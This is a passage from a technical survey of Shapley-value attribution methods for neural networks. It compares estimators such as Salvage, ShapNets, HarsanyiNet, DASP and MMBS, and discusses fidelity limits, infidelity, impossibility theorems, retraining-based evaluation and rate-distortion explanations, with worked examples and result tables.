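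ViT-Shapley applies FastSHAP to vision transformers, image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025), in *SALVAGE*, modified it in two ways. Their explainer, Salvage, gives each patch one score for when it is visible, φ⁺, and another for when it is hidden, φ⁻. It adds up the scores that apply to a partly hidden image and converts the sum into class probabilities:

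$$u(S) = \text{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i^{+} + \sum_{i \notin S}\phi_i^{-}\Bigr)$$

Training brings these probabilities close to the classifier's own. The attribution of a patch is φ⁺ − φ⁻.

The second change is that Salvage uses its current attributions to decide which patches to hide. Random masks often produce mostly confident predictions or mostly unconfident ones, so the explainer gets few examples of the other kind. If three patches have scores of 0, 1 and 3, Salvage picks them with probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Half the masks keep the chosen patches and half hide them.

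With these changes, even perfect training would not guarantee exact Shapley values. The theorem behind KernelSHAP requires squared errors and particular weights on the coalitions. Salvage replaces the squared error with a measure of distance between probability distributions, and its guided sampling changes the weights.

Naouar and colleagues tested Salvage on a vision transformer with four image datasets: pet breeds, everyday objects (ImageNette), bone X-rays (MURA) and white blood cells (WBC). They hid patches from least to most important, then in the reverse order, and recorded the predicted probability as they did so. The table gives the difference between the average probabilities for the two orders. Higher is better, and a random ranking scores 0. RISE, an older method, scores patches by the predictions on thousands of randomly masked images.

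| Method | Pets | ImageNette | MURA | WBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 27.4 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 11.8 |
| RISE | 63.7 | 22.9 | 56.5 | 20.7 |
| ViT-Shapley | 61.1 | 40.3 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Salvage | 68.5 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 69.7 |

Salvage ranked the patches best on all four datasets. But the score used for this comparison depends only on the ranking and doesn't compare the estimates with exact Shapley values, so it doesn't measure estimation error.

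The explainers took about 18,000 training steps, each with 64 images and 32 masks per image, for a total of about 37 million masked images. Compared with a sampling method that uses 10,000 evaluations per image, training saves evaluations after about 3,700 explanations. Naouar and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on masked images so that it could handle hidden patches.

Because Salvage predicts class probabilities, it can replace the classifier it was trained to explain. It was less accurate than the classifier by 0.8 percentage points on ImageNette, 2.6 points on the pets and 1.5 points on the X-rays, and equally accurate on the blood cells. Naouar and colleagues call the result a fully explainable classifier. A sum of patch scores does determine the prediction, but the explainer computes each score from the whole image, so hiding one patch can change the scores of all the others.

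### Networks with built-in Shapley values

A third approach is to build the network so that its Shapley values are easy to compute. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) describes ShapNets, networks built from small modules that each take two to four inputs. With so few inputs, a module can evaluate every coalition and compute its Shapley values exactly. A module with two inputs has four coalitions, and Wang and colleagues report that ShapNets need roughly four times the computation of an ordinary network with a similar number of weights.

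A Shallow ShapNet adds up the outputs of many modules. By linearity, adding up the modules' Shapley values gives exact values for the whole network. However, no interaction can involve more features than one module has inputs. A Deep ShapNet avoids this limit by feeding the Shapley values from one layer into the next. Because this chains layers together as DeepSHAP does, its attributions need not be exact, though they still add up to the correct total.

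When attributions are available during training, a developer can also penalise undesirable ones. On breast cancer data, a penalty on large attributions raised the sparsity measure from 0.21 to 0.84, while accuracy stayed at 96%.

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, found a way to allow larger interactions without losing exactness. Each unit in a HarsanyiNet acts as an AND gate. It takes inputs from a few units in the layer below and switches off if any of them is off. A unit is therefore active only when every feature it depends on, directly or through other units, is present. Let *R_u* be this set of features for unit *u*, *z_u* the unit's activation and *w_u* its weight in the output. The output is the weighted sum of all the units, so each unit contributes *w_u z_u* to the interaction of its own set. Dividing these contributions equally gives the Shapley values:

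$$\phi_i = \sum_{u:\ i \in R_u} \frac{w_u z_u}{|R_u|}$$

The study-room classifier from the section on occlusion would need only two units. One depends on the book and contributes 3, and the other depends on all three objects and contributes 2. Dividing each unit's contribution equally among the objects it depends on gives the same Shapley values as in that section. Computing these attributions takes one forward pass and some simple arithmetic.

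A HarsanyiNet can represent at most as many interactions as it has units. Chen, Lou and colleagues argue that this is enough, because they found only a few large interactions in the ordinary networks they examined. But redundant features are a difficult case. In an OR model with 12 features, each of the 4,095 non-empty sets of features has an interaction of 1 or −1, so the 300-unit networks they trained on tabular data could not represent it exactly.

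The table shows their measurements, with errors given as RMSEs against exact Shapley values. The first error column is for the Deep ShapNet's own attributions, and the last two are for DeepSHAP and FastSHAP when they explain a HarsanyiNet. HarsanyiNets and Shallow ShapNets had errors below one millionth on every dataset, which is only rounding error.

| Dataset | HarsanyiNet accuracy | Shallow ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet accuracy | Deep ShapNet error | DeepSHAP error | FastSHAP error |
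|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 40.2% | 93.9% | 0.89 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 20.5% | 73.5% | 0.41 | – | – |
| Census | 84.6% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Yeast | 59.9% | 57.2% | 59.7% | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.47 |
| TV news | 82.2% | 79.7% | 82.5% | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

On the three tabular datasets, which have 8 to 12 features, all three kinds of network had similar accuracy. On the images, the Shallow ShapNet was much less accurate because it models interactions only within small groups of features.

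Wang and colleagues reported that the Deep ShapNets reached accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 82.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These were slightly better than a convolutional network of the same size. Chen, Lou and colleagues got much lower accuracies when they ran the published code, even taking the best of ten attempts. If Wang and colleagues' figures are used instead, the HarsanyiNet's lead over the Deep ShapNets on CIFAR-10 falls from 16 points to 7, and it does slightly worse than they do on MNIST.

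DeepSHAP's errors in the table are large, and Wang and colleagues also found large errors when they applied it to their own networks. On the yeast data, its average error for a trained Deep ShapNet was 0.31, compared with 0.05 for the network's own attributions. But both tests used unusual architectures. DeepSHAP's rules suit ordinary layers, so it may be more accurate on the networks it was designed for.

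HarsanyiNets were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, a HarsanyiNet reached 95.5% accuracy and a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, reached 97.9%. On chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, a HarsanyiNet reached 96.8%, slightly better than a specialised network's 96.3%. Each pass through the training data took about twice as long as for an ordinary network of the same size, and 2.6 times as long on the census data.

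To test the HarsanyiNet's exactness on images, Chen, Lou and colleagues computed reference values by varying only 12 features per image and leaving the others in place. For whole images, they compared the HarsanyiNet with permutation sampling. On MNIST, the RMSE between the two fell from 0.017 to 0.012 as the number of iterations doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. Sampling noise alone would shrink by the same factor, the square root of 2, which suggests that the remaining difference came from sampling and not from the HarsanyiNet.

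The more important qualification is that the HarsanyiNet's features for images are positions in the output of a convolutional layer, not pixels. For the flowers and X-rays, the features came from deep inside a separate, pretrained network. Removing such a feature means setting an internal signal to zero, which is different from blacking out part of the picture. The attributions are exact for this kind of removal, but they don't measure the effect of hiding pixels.

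DASP, DeepSHAP and FastSHAP can explain an existing network, but ShapNets and HarsanyiNets cannot. A company that wants to know why its current classifier rejected an image would have to replace the classifier before it could use ShapNets or HarsanyiNets.

### DASP after 2019

Later researchers have cited DASP more often than they have tested it. It is missing from the main comparisons by Wang and colleagues and by Chen, Lou and colleagues, and from the ten methods that Naouar and colleagues compared with Salvage.

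DASP runs only on networks in which every layer has formulas for means and variances. Ancona and colleagues' formulas don't cover a transformer's attention layers, which multiply activations by one another, or its normalisation layers, which divide by a quantity computed from the activations. Ancona and colleagues hoped to extend DASP to recurrent networks.

DASP also assumes a fixed baseline. A user who wants marginal Shapley values can run it once for each background row and average the results, but 100 rows take 100 times the computation. As it stands, the algorithm cannot compute conditional Shapley values, because the replacement for an absent feature would depend on which other features are present.

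Baseline Shapley values are also slow to approximate for large images. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) write in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* that, to their knowledge, earlier researchers had computed these values only for very small images, for which they cite the DASP paper, or with as few as 10 samples. When they treated every colour value of every pixel as a feature, permutation sampling took 696 seconds to process one random order for a ResNet-50 and 6,064 seconds (about 100 minutes) for a vision transformer with larger images.

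At these speeds, DASP with ten coalition sizes, which takes about as much computation as 40 random orders, would need nearly 8 hours per image for the ResNet-50 and 67 hours for the transformer, even if it had rules for all the layers. Treating the transformer's 576 patches as the features would cut this to about five minutes. But it would also make DASP's first approximation less accurate, because a bell curve is a poor description of a unit that takes only two values. Each unit in the transformer's first layer depends on a single patch, so it has one value when the patch is present and another when it is absent.

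Schut and colleagues' own method, MMBS, puts the features in random order, divides them into large blocks (eight, for example), and switches them from the baseline to the input one block at a time instead of one feature at a time. At a random point during each switch, it uses the gradient of the output to divide the change among the block's features, as Integrated Gradients would. With eight blocks, each order requires eight gradient calculations, which take 0.23 seconds for the ResNet-50 and 0.28 seconds for the transformer.

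The speedup introduces a small bias. Two features fall into the same block in about one in eight orderings, and the method then divides their interaction as Integrated Gradients does, rather than equally. With a single block the method is Integrated Gradients, and with one feature per block it approximates the Shapley value.

To measure this bias, Schut and colleagues used a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, with permutation sampling over 10,000 orders as the reference. They divided the squared error by the sum of the squared reference values, so a map of all zeros would score 1. With eight or more blocks, the error was close to zero after 10,000 repetitions. With one block, it stayed above 1.1, so Integrated Gradients was further from the Shapley values than a map of all zeros. Ancona and colleagues also found that Integrated Gradients approximates Shapley values poorly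 on image networks.

Schut and colleagues had no reliable reference for the two large networks, because permutation sampling with 10,000 orders would have taken months or years per image. Instead, they compared MMBS with much shorter sampling runs and with longer runs of MMBS itself, and found that it converged in a similar way.

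## What an accurate Shapley value does not guarantee about the model

The experiments in the previous section measured how close an estimate came to the exact Shapley value. But readers of an attribution map often want to know what the model would do if some of the features were missing, and for that purpose even an exact Shapley value can be badly wrong.

### Two distances

An attribution implies a value for every coalition, namely the sum of its members' attributions. Write φ for the exact Shapley value and φ̂ for an estimate of it. The gap between the model's value for a coalition and the implied one has two parts:

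$$v(S) - \sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i = \Bigl[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr] + \sum_{i \in S}\bigl(\phi_i - \hat\phi_i\bigr)$$

The final sum comes from estimation error, and a better estimator shrinks it. The bracket is the fidelity error of the exact Shapley values. It depends only on the model, the input and the method of removing features, so extra computation does not change it.

In the four-feature neuron, the gap between the actual output and the output implied by the Shapley values is largest for the coalition that contains only D. D's Shapley value implies an output of −4/3, which the neuron can never produce, and the actual output is 0. DASP's estimation error on D changes this gap by 0.008, or less than 1%.

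The bracket has a simple form in terms of interactions. If a set *T* lies only partly inside *S*, its interaction is absent from *v*(*S*), but the Shapley values still credit the members inside *S* with their shares of it:

$$v(S) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = -\sum_{T\ \text{partly in}\ S} \frac{|T\cap S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

In the AND and OR models, these misplaced shares can cause errors nearly as large as the output. With ten features, every exact Shapley value is 0.1 in both models, which implies that removing any one feature lowers the output by 0.1. The output actually falls by 1 under AND and doesn't change under OR. With *n* features, the fidelity error for a single removal under AND is 1 − 1/*n*, which grows with *n*. Under OR, the error is largest when all features but one are removed. With ten features, the attributions then imply a drop of 0.9, but the output stays at 1.

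### Sensitivity-n

Two years before DASP, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this gap into a test. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-*n* if, for every set *R* of *n* features, the attributions in the set add up to the change in output when the baseline replaces all of them:

$$\sum_{i \in R} a_i = f(x) - f(x_{F \setminus R}) \qquad \text{for every } R \text{ with } |R| = n$$

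Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. With *N* features in total, Sensitivity-*N* is completeness, so Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy it.

No attribution can satisfy it for every *n* unless the model has no interactions. Sensitivity-1 forces each attribution to equal the feature's occlusion score. The conditions for larger sets then require that

$$v(S) = v(F) - \sum_{i \notin S} o_i$$

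for every coalition, so each feature must add the same amount whatever else is present. The number of conditions shows how demanding this is. With 18 features, Sensitivity-2 alone places 153 conditions on 18 numbers. Ancona and colleagues state their own version for occlusion and four gradient-based methods, which all satisfy Sensitivity-*n* for every *n* only if the model behaves linearly. Their condition is stricter than the absence of interactions because it has to hold for gradient times input as well.

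The neuron shows how the errors vary with the number of features removed. For each number, the table gives the root mean squared difference between the implied and actual change in output, over all sets of that size.

| Features removed | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion is exact at four only because the neuron's interactions happen to offset one another.

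Real networks have too many sets of features to test, so Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of *n* features per input, for *n* from 1 to about 80% of the features. For each *n*, they calculated the correlation between the sum of the attributions and the change in output, and averaged it over a thousand inputs from each dataset. The networks classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. Occlusion did best for small *n*, but its correlation fell steadily as *n* grew in every experiment. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT often did better on large sets. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every size, which suggests that the network treated each word independently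 of its context.

In one example, an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle and occlusion did not. The researchers then removed pixels one at a time, in each method's order of attribution. At first, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster, but after about 20 removals, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Removing a single pixel from the middle changes the output little while its neighbours remain, so occlusion gives it a low score, as it does for a feature in an OR function. Removing many of these pixels together lowers the output considerably.

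These experiments did not include Shapley values. Correlation is also a lenient measure, since multiplying every attribution by ten leaves it unchanged. It is useless for the AND model because all feature sets of a given size have the same attribution sum and cause the same change in output. This leaves no variation to correlate, even when the attributions are wrong.

### Infidelity and the choice of removals

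Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. If *R* is a random set of features and the baseline is zero, the infidelity of an attribution *a* is

$$\text{INFD}(a) = \mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R} a_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x_{F \setminus R})\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The full definition lets the features change by any random amount, for example towards a noisy baseline. The user has to choose the distribution of *R*, and that choice determines which attribution scores best.

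If *R* is always a single feature, occlusion has an infidelity of zero. If *R* always contains every feature, any attribution that satisfies completeness has an infidelity of zero. If the changes are tiny shifts of one feature, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If *R* follows the distribution from which KernelSHAP draws its coalitions, the Shapley values have the lowest infidelity of all attributions that satisfy completeness.

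The result for Shapley values follows from the regression theorem behind KernelSHAP. When the attributions have the correct total, the error in the predicted effect of removing *R* has the same size as the error in the predicted value of the remaining features. KernelSHAP also gives a coalition and its complement the same weight, so predicting removal effects is the same least-squares problem as predicting coalition values.

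In the neuron, each method wins on its own ground:

| Removals | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP's distribution | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Shapley values are the best additive summary of what happens when features are removed, under one particular weighting. A poor infidelity score may only mean that the test used different removals from those for which the method is optimal. Yeh and colleagues themselves doubt that removing scattered pixels is informative, because the surrounding pixels carry much the same information, and suggest removing square patches instead.

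But the lowest possible average error can still be high. For the AND model with ten features, the root mean squared error of the Shapley values under KernelSHAP's distribution is 0.58, on an output that is always 0 or 1. The average also doesn't show how widely the error varies between coalitions. For the neuron, the errors range from 1/6 to 4/3 across the coalitions that are neither empty nor full, and the four Shapley values don't indicate which coalition has which error.

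A user of KernelSHAP or permutation sampling can check these errors on the coalitions already sampled, without running the model again. DASP never compares its attributions with the model's output on an occluded input, but a separate check takes little computation. For the Parkinson's network, testing 100 random removals would add less than a tenth to DASP's computation.

### The least error that any attribution can have

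In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) showed that no other attribution would match the AND model well either. They used a linear program to find the smallest total absolute error, summed over all possible removals, that any set of per-feature scores can reach. This minimum grew roughly exponentially from 2 to 20 features, and they conjecture that it continues to do so.

For an even number of features *d*, the minimum has an exact formula. The AND model treats its features alike, so giving them all the same score *a* is as good as any other choice, and the total error is

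$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{d}{k}\,|1 - k\,a|$$

This is smallest at *a* = 2/*d*, where it equals

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$$

With ten features, the minimum total is 251, reached when each feature scores 0.2. Giving each feature its Shapley value of 0.1 produces a total of 511, about twice the minimum.

The formula confirms that the minimum total error grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of possible removals grows faster, so the minimum error per removal falls from about 0.25 with ten features to 0.18 with twenty. An attribution can therefore be fairly accurate for random removals of about half the features but far off when only one is removed. At *a* = 0.2, the implied drop for a single removal is 0.2, while the true drop is 1.

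You et al. also found that adding features to an empty input gives a very different result for the same model. In this test, an attribution of zero for every feature is wrong only for the full coalition, because the AND model outputs 0 for all the others. An explanation with no content is almost perfect by this measure, so a low total error doesn't make an explanation informative.

### Important features with a score of zero

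João Marques-Silva and his co-authors make a more radical objection, which concerns the exact values themselves. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, illustrate it with a regression tree that has two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two features are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 for the input being explained, (1, 1). As long as feature 1 stays at 1, changing feature 2 does not change the output. Yet the Shapley value is 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2.

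Létoffé and colleagues judge attributions using abductive explanations, a concept from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the prediction, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Here the only abductive explanation consists of feature 1, so only feature 1 is relevant. Létoffé and colleagues call an attribution misleading if it gives zero to a relevant feature or a nonzero score to an irrelevant one, so these Shapley values are misleading for both features.

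The zero is correct as an average. Learning that feature 1 equals 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if feature 2 is unknown, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if feature 2 is known, so the two effects cancel. The common reading of a zero as "no contribution", which goes back to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, is wrong here. Relevance also has a weakness, because it depends on how large a change in the output must be to count. The 2024 paper sets a tolerance of 0.5 for this tree, and an output of 1.5 is within 0.5 of 1, so feature 2 would also be relevant by the paper's own definition, though the example works if any change counts.

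On this tree, with a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion gives −0.5 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2, while the baseline Shapley values are 0.5 and 1. If any change in the prediction counts, occlusion always gives an irrelevant feature zero, because changing that feature alone cannot change the prediction. It can still give zero to relevant features, as it does for OR.

Such cases also occur beyond one small tree. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four up, there are yes-or-no classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) adds a continuous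 model with the same fault. These results prove that bad cases exist, but they don't show how often trained models produce them.

The proposed repair keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function. A coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. On the tree, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this value function a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

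The guarantee makes computing the repaired scores NP-hard, even for the deterministic, decomposable circuits on which ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that no score with this guarantee can avoid this hardness, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is already NP-hard for very simple classifiers. The program nuSHAP therefore estimates the repaired scores by permutation sampling, and for complex models it checks the guarantee only against a sample of data points.

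Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data and 0.70 on another small dataset, but 0.05 on one boosted-tree task and zero on MNIST. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings is therefore too sweeping. Disagreement between the rankings also does not show which is better, because the two programs estimate different quantities.

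The repair also doesn't solve the problem of OR and AND. Under OR, fixing any one feature guarantees the output, and under AND, only fixing all of them does. The new value function is therefore the same as the old one in both models, and every feature again scores 1/*n*. The repaired scores show which features can matter, but they still don't predict what happens when one of them is removed.

### The impossibility theorems

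*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from attributions about the effect of small changes to a feature. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. The paper's theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

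The idea behind the proof can be shown with one feature, whose value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Suppose two models both output 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The first rises steadily, while the second climbs to 1.5 at 0.75 and is still falling at 1. By completeness, both attributions are 1, but increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends this to many features, because in a model that adds up separate functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function, so some model has any given combination of local behaviour and attribution.

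Formally, the inference is a hypothesis test, such as using the attribution alone to decide between "increasing" and "decreasing". For each of the two kinds of model, the test has a lowest probability of a correct decision across all models of that kind. The theorem is that these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. It requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and the class of possible models to include certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary ReLU networks do.

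Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether Shapley values are more informative on trained networks than in the worst case their theorem describes. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. They then changed single features by up to 10% of their range and measured how the output changed. In almost every setting, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting both the direction of the change and whether the feature mattered. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The Shapley values were estimates, so some of their failures may be due to sampling, but the theorem also applies to exact values.

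A stronger reply is that Shapley values were never meant to show the model's slope near the input, because they compare the input with a baseline that may be far away. The same construction also applies to occlusion, which equals the Shapley value when the model has no interactions. The theorem does not settle whether an attribution helps predict the effect of setting a feature to its baseline, and for a single feature, occlusion measures exactly that effect.

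Still, people do draw such conclusions from Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. That inference is unsafe even for removals because, as the tree above shows, effects of opposite sign can average to zero.

They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that settle it. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to test whether any of ten watermark pixels matters, detecting a 1% change in output with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the pixels vary by 5% and that the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features examined together, so the method works best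 for narrow questions.

### Deletion tests and retraining

Many researchers judge attributions by a deletion test, as Naouar and colleagues did for Salvage. The test removes features in order of attribution and records how quickly the output falls. It runs the model on occluded inputs, but only along a single sequence of removals. If the model computes the AND of its features, removing any one of them drops the output to zero, so every ranking gets the same score.

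A more common complaint is that an image with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may fall for that reason alone. In 2019, Sara Hooker and others proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy is taken to mean a better explanation. By this test, many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

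*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., AAAI 2026) argues that the fault lies largely in ROAR. The test assumes that little useful information remains once the top features are removed. But a model may not use all the useful information in its data. If two features are copies of each other and the model relies on only one, a correct explanation ranks that one first. When it is removed, the retrained model uses the copy and stays accurate, so the correct explanation scores poorly.

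They trace much of the distortion to features with negative attributions, which ROAR removes last. Such a feature can carry a lot of information about the correct class. Suppose a classifier gives three classes equal scores, and a feature then adds 1 to the score of the correct class, 3 to another class and nothing to the third. When the scores are converted to probabilities, the correct class falls from 33% to 11%, even though the feature raised its score. The feature's attribution is therefore negative, so ROAR leaves it in the data while removing others, and the new model can learn from it.

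Cai and colleagues suggest ranking features by absolute attribution, or reversing the test by retraining on only the top-ranked features. In an example with Integrated Gradients and 90% of the features removed, keeping the top features gave over 20% higher accuracy than ROAR's procedure. Removing features by absolute attribution gave the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal. Both results suggest that the attributions had identified useful features. A faster variant adjusts only the original network's final layer. They report that it is 100 times as fast as full retraining when it also uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes.

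Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar but changes the model, so a good score is evidence about the information in the features more than about the network the user wanted to explain. Adjusting only the final layer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For fidelity as defined here, the original model's output on the occluded input is the right comparison even when that input is strange, because baseline Shapley values are averages over such inputs. If those outputs are meaningless, the exact Shapley values have the same defect, and the user needs a different baseline or a different way of removing features.

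## Methods that constrain fidelity directly

A user who wants to know which features hold the output in place can make that a condition of the search. Subset erasure looks for the smallest coalition whose output stays within a margin *m* of the original:

$$\min_{S \subseteq F} |S| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |f(x) - f(x_S)| \le m$$

If the model returns a probability for each class, a divergence between the two sets of probabilities can replace the absolute difference. A coalition that meets the condition is a sufficient set. By construction, its features alone preserve the output to within *m*. The condition does not constrain the output for any other coalition.

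### A sufficient set and shares of the output

Suppose a model has three features, all present. In one version, any one of them is enough for an output of 1, and in the other, all three are necessary.

| | Any one suffices | All three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Occlusion scores | 0 each | 1 each |
| Smallest sufficient set | {1}, {2} or {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

As before, the Shapley values are the same for both versions. Erasure distinguishes them because it can remove two features at once in the first version and none in the second. But a search returns only one of the first version's three single-feature sets, and a user who sees {1} may wrongly conclude that the model ignores features 2 and 3. There can be many equally good answers. A model that needs any five of its ten features has 252 smallest sufficient sets.

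This also happens in trained models. In *ZORRO*, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph and found that the same prediction can have several sufficient sets with no features in common.

In the four-feature neuron, A alone gives an output of 2, the same as the full input, because the contributions of B, C and D cancel. With a margin of zero, the smallest sufficient set is therefore {A}. This set correctly predicts that removing B, C and D together leaves the output unchanged, but it doesn't show that removing D alone would double the output.

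### Searching for the smallest set

With a fixed baseline, checking one coalition takes a single network evaluation, but a 25-word sentence has 33.6 million coalitions. A much faster exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. A network can encode a logical formula, with present features as true variables, and the search then means finding a solution with the fewest true variables, which is NP-hard.

Deleting features one at a time is faster but can fail at the first step. No single deletion leaves the neuron's output at 2, so a program that deletes a feature only if the output stays the same would keep all four. Beam search, which follows several partial solutions at once, reduces this risk but needs more evaluations. Ranking features by occlusion score has the problem with redundant features described earlier.

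The baseline can also make the answer trivial. In an example from Funke and colleagues, a model sums the values of four nodes and returns class 1 if the total is at least zero. A baseline of all zeros gives a total of zero, so the empty set is sufficient for class 1. But if one of the absent values were −1, the class would change. Funke and colleagues therefore fill in the absent features at random and look for a set that preserves the prediction for most fillings.

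### Rate-distortion explanation

Macdonald and colleagues had earlier built the same idea into an optimisation problem in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. Let *y* be an input that keeps the features in *S* and draws the rest from a reference distribution. The distortion of *S* is half the expected squared change in the output, and the rate is the size of the smallest set that keeps the distortion below a limit ε:

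$$\text{dist}(S) = \mathbb{E}_y\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl(f(x) - f(y)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \qquad\qquad R(\varepsilon) = \min\{|S| : \text{dist}(S) \le \varepsilon\}$$

For a classifier that outputs 0 or 1, a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2 means that the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ. Deciding whether some set of a given size achieves this is NP^PP-complete when δ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. An algorithm has to search for the set and, for each candidate, count how many ways of filling in the other features preserve the output. Researchers consider such problems much harder than NP-hard search alone.

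Finding even an approximately smallest set of features is hard in the worst case. Keeping all *d* features gives a set at most *d* times as large as the smallest. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a factor of *d*^0.99.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature on a long extra list is 1. In the input being explained, all features are 1. Each variable of the formula is the AND of many copies, so it is almost certainly false when features are filled in at random, unless the explanation fixes its copies. If the formula has a solution, fixing the copies of its true variables is enough to preserve the output; otherwise, the explanation must fix nearly the whole extra list. With a long enough list, even a rough estimate of the smallest set's size would be enough to determine whether the formula has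 a solution.

Macdonald and colleagues therefore relax the problem. Each feature receives a score *s_i* between 0 and 1, which mixes its actual value with a random value *n_i*, and gradient descent minimises the distortion plus a penalty on the scores:

$$y_i = s_i x_i + (1-s_i)\,n_i \qquad\qquad \min_{s \in [0,1]^d}\ \text{dist}(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

A larger λ gives a sparser explanation. The relaxed search has no guarantee of finding the smallest set.

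### One Gaussian propagation, two objectives

Each step of the descent needs the distortion, which depends only on the mean and variance of the output:

$$\text{dist}(s) = \tfrac12\bigl(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(y)]\bigr)^2 + \tfrac12\,\text{Var}[f(y)]$$

Rate-distortion explanation computes the output's mean and variance by the same layer-by-layer moment matching as DASP, with the same ReLU formulas from Gast and Roth. It starts from random feature values and uses both moments, whereas DASP starts from a random coalition of a fixed size and uses only the mean.

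In the neuron, suppose A is present and the other features together contribute a random amount with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. As in the DASP example, the ReLU formulas then give an output with a mean of 2.050 and a variance of 1.740. Rate-distortion explanation compares this with the original output of 2:

$$\tfrac12(2 - 2.050)^2 + \tfrac12 \times 1.740 \approx 0.87$$

Almost all of this distortion comes from the variance. Keeping A preserves the average output but not the individual outputs, so A is not a sufficient set under this kind of random filling.

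One version of the method ignores correlations between units, as DASP does, and the other tracks them approximately. The second stores a low-rank factor of the covariance matrix, with 30 columns in the experiments, and multiplies each unit's row by the probability that its input to the ReLU is positive. This rule would keep the two identical hidden units in the earlier network perfectly correlated, so their difference would have zero variance and DASP's false attributions would disappear. The rule is still inexact. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 2, it gives an output variance of 0.5, while the exact Gaussian formula gives 0.682.

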